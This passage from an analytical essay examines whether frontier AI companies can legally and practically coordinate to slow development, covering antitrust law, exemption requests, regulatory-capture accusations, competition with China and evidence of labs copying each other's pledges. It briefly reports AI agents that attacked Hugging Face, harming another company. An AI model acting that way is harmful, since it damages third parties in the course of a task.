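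If the plaintiffs are right, the messages most useful for coordination also carry the most legal risk. A company is fairly safe if it announces that it will delay whatever its rivals do. But an offer to delay if others do invites them to accept, and their acceptance may look like an agreement. OpenAI's proposal for limits agreed between companies would therefore need more legal protection than Anthropic's delay.

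Companies have asked for that protection. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) records that Anthropic had wanted regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. In September Amodei went further and asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes this as permission for rivals to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

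Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect the leading companies from challengers. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any company with concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work, so no exemption is needed.

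These officials may be right about most safety work, but that does not settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, because such information differs from prices, output and business plans. An agreement about when to train or release a model directly concerns output and plans, so the statement offers it little protection.

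Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that lawyers disagree about how courts would treat an agreement between AI companies to slow development. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. Antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. Bergmayer thinks the companies should have proposed shared safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect.

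David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He would defend such agreements under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows competitors to accept some limits if a legitimate joint project needs them. Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the division, warns about companies agreeing not to adopt safety measures. European regulators fined carmakers about a billion dollars after the companies worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to go beyond what the law required. A common safety standard could cause similar trouble if companies also agreed not to exceed it.

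Whether an agreement between competitors is legal depends largely on which test a court applies. A court can condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. For others, it weighs benefits against harm under the rule of reason. An earlier article in Lawfare proposed that the government promise to use the rule of reason for safety research done in good faith. The government had withdrawn its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. It asked for comments on new ones in 2026 but had not replaced the old ones by that summer, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

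Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for its view in advance, a route that ProMarket recommended for an earlier security alliance led by Anthropic. A favourable answer would make a government lawsuit unlikely, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing.

### Capture, doubters and developers outside the pledges

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in the dangers. He may be right, but rules can protect the leading companies whatever their motives. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, made this point after Amodei's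 second essay, arguing that the companies rich enough to comply would write the rules and shut others out.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that capture works this way. According to UA.News, he argues that it usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while AI companies are making their case in public to people who largely distrust them. His argument is weaker where lobbying is private. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it.

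Sacks proposed a test of his own on the night of 12 September. If OpenAI and Anthropic didn't slow down voluntarily, he wrote, people would know that the calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Anthropic's delay partly passes this test, since it took effect without any law. But it isn't conclusive, because a company that expected to gain from regulation might also accept a short delay to win support for it.

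In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that the company proposing to set the pace was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, didn't endorse the September call. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. He also distinguished between giving up on building better cars and refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. His later praise for the accord fits this view, since the accord asks companies to control their models but not to slow down.

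His argument works best when the customer is the one harmed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed another company, so OpenAI's customers had no direct reason to stop buying. Competition between sellers does little to prevent such harm, as in the race model, where the developers' earnings did not count damage to everyone else.

Developers who have promised nothing limit what the others can do. Hassabis praised Amodei's essay, but Google then released four advanced Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google broke no promise, but a rival that slows down while Google carries on is in the position of a hunter who waits for the stag alone.

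Competition with China sets a wider limit on slowing down. Amodei wrote in September that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones, or the Chinese projects would pull ahead. He estimated that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Chinese state media objected that his plan was meant to preserve American dominance, and China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't commit either side to slowing down.

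Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough. In September he wanted companies to set standards together while they waited for legislation. By November he argued that only law could ensure widespread compliance. He proposed that government agencies or licensed organisations test models and have the power to block any that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An American law like this would bind Google and Meta as well as Anthropic, which a pledge by Anthropic can't do. It wouldn't bind developers in China, so he also wants international agreements and continued limits on exports of advanced chips.

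### How much the companies matched one another

The companies matched each other most closely on outside evaluators. Altman copied Anthropic's promise within hours, METR's staff were working inside Anthropic about five weeks later, and OpenAI had signed with its four assessors within ten weeks of the promise. OpenAI's version was narrower, and its announcement cited the White House accord rather than Altman's pledge. OpenAI had also backed a bill in Congress that would require outside evaluators, so it may have expected to need them anyway.

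The companies show much less sign of slowing down in response to one another. OpenAI paused some of its work in August and September, before Anthropic announced its delay, and responded to the announcement with a proposal but no new delay. Google's four releases also came before the announcement, so they are weak evidence of how Google will react to it.

Even where companies did copy each other, pledges may not have been the cause. OpenAI halted work in August, weeks before the September statements, which suggests that an accident can slow a company without any action by its rivals. California sued OpenAI over dozens of incidents in the same week that the company named its assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In July, Hassabis had proposed a joint body to test models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one before Amodei wrote his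 first essay.

Amodei said no incident set off Anthropic's delay, but he had given the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The leading companies watched the same accidents, faced the same politicians and read each other's statements over the same few months, so they might have acted alike without any pledges. There would be stronger evidence that the pledges had an effect if a company delayed a model after a rival had done so, without having suffered a new accident or faced a new legal threat.
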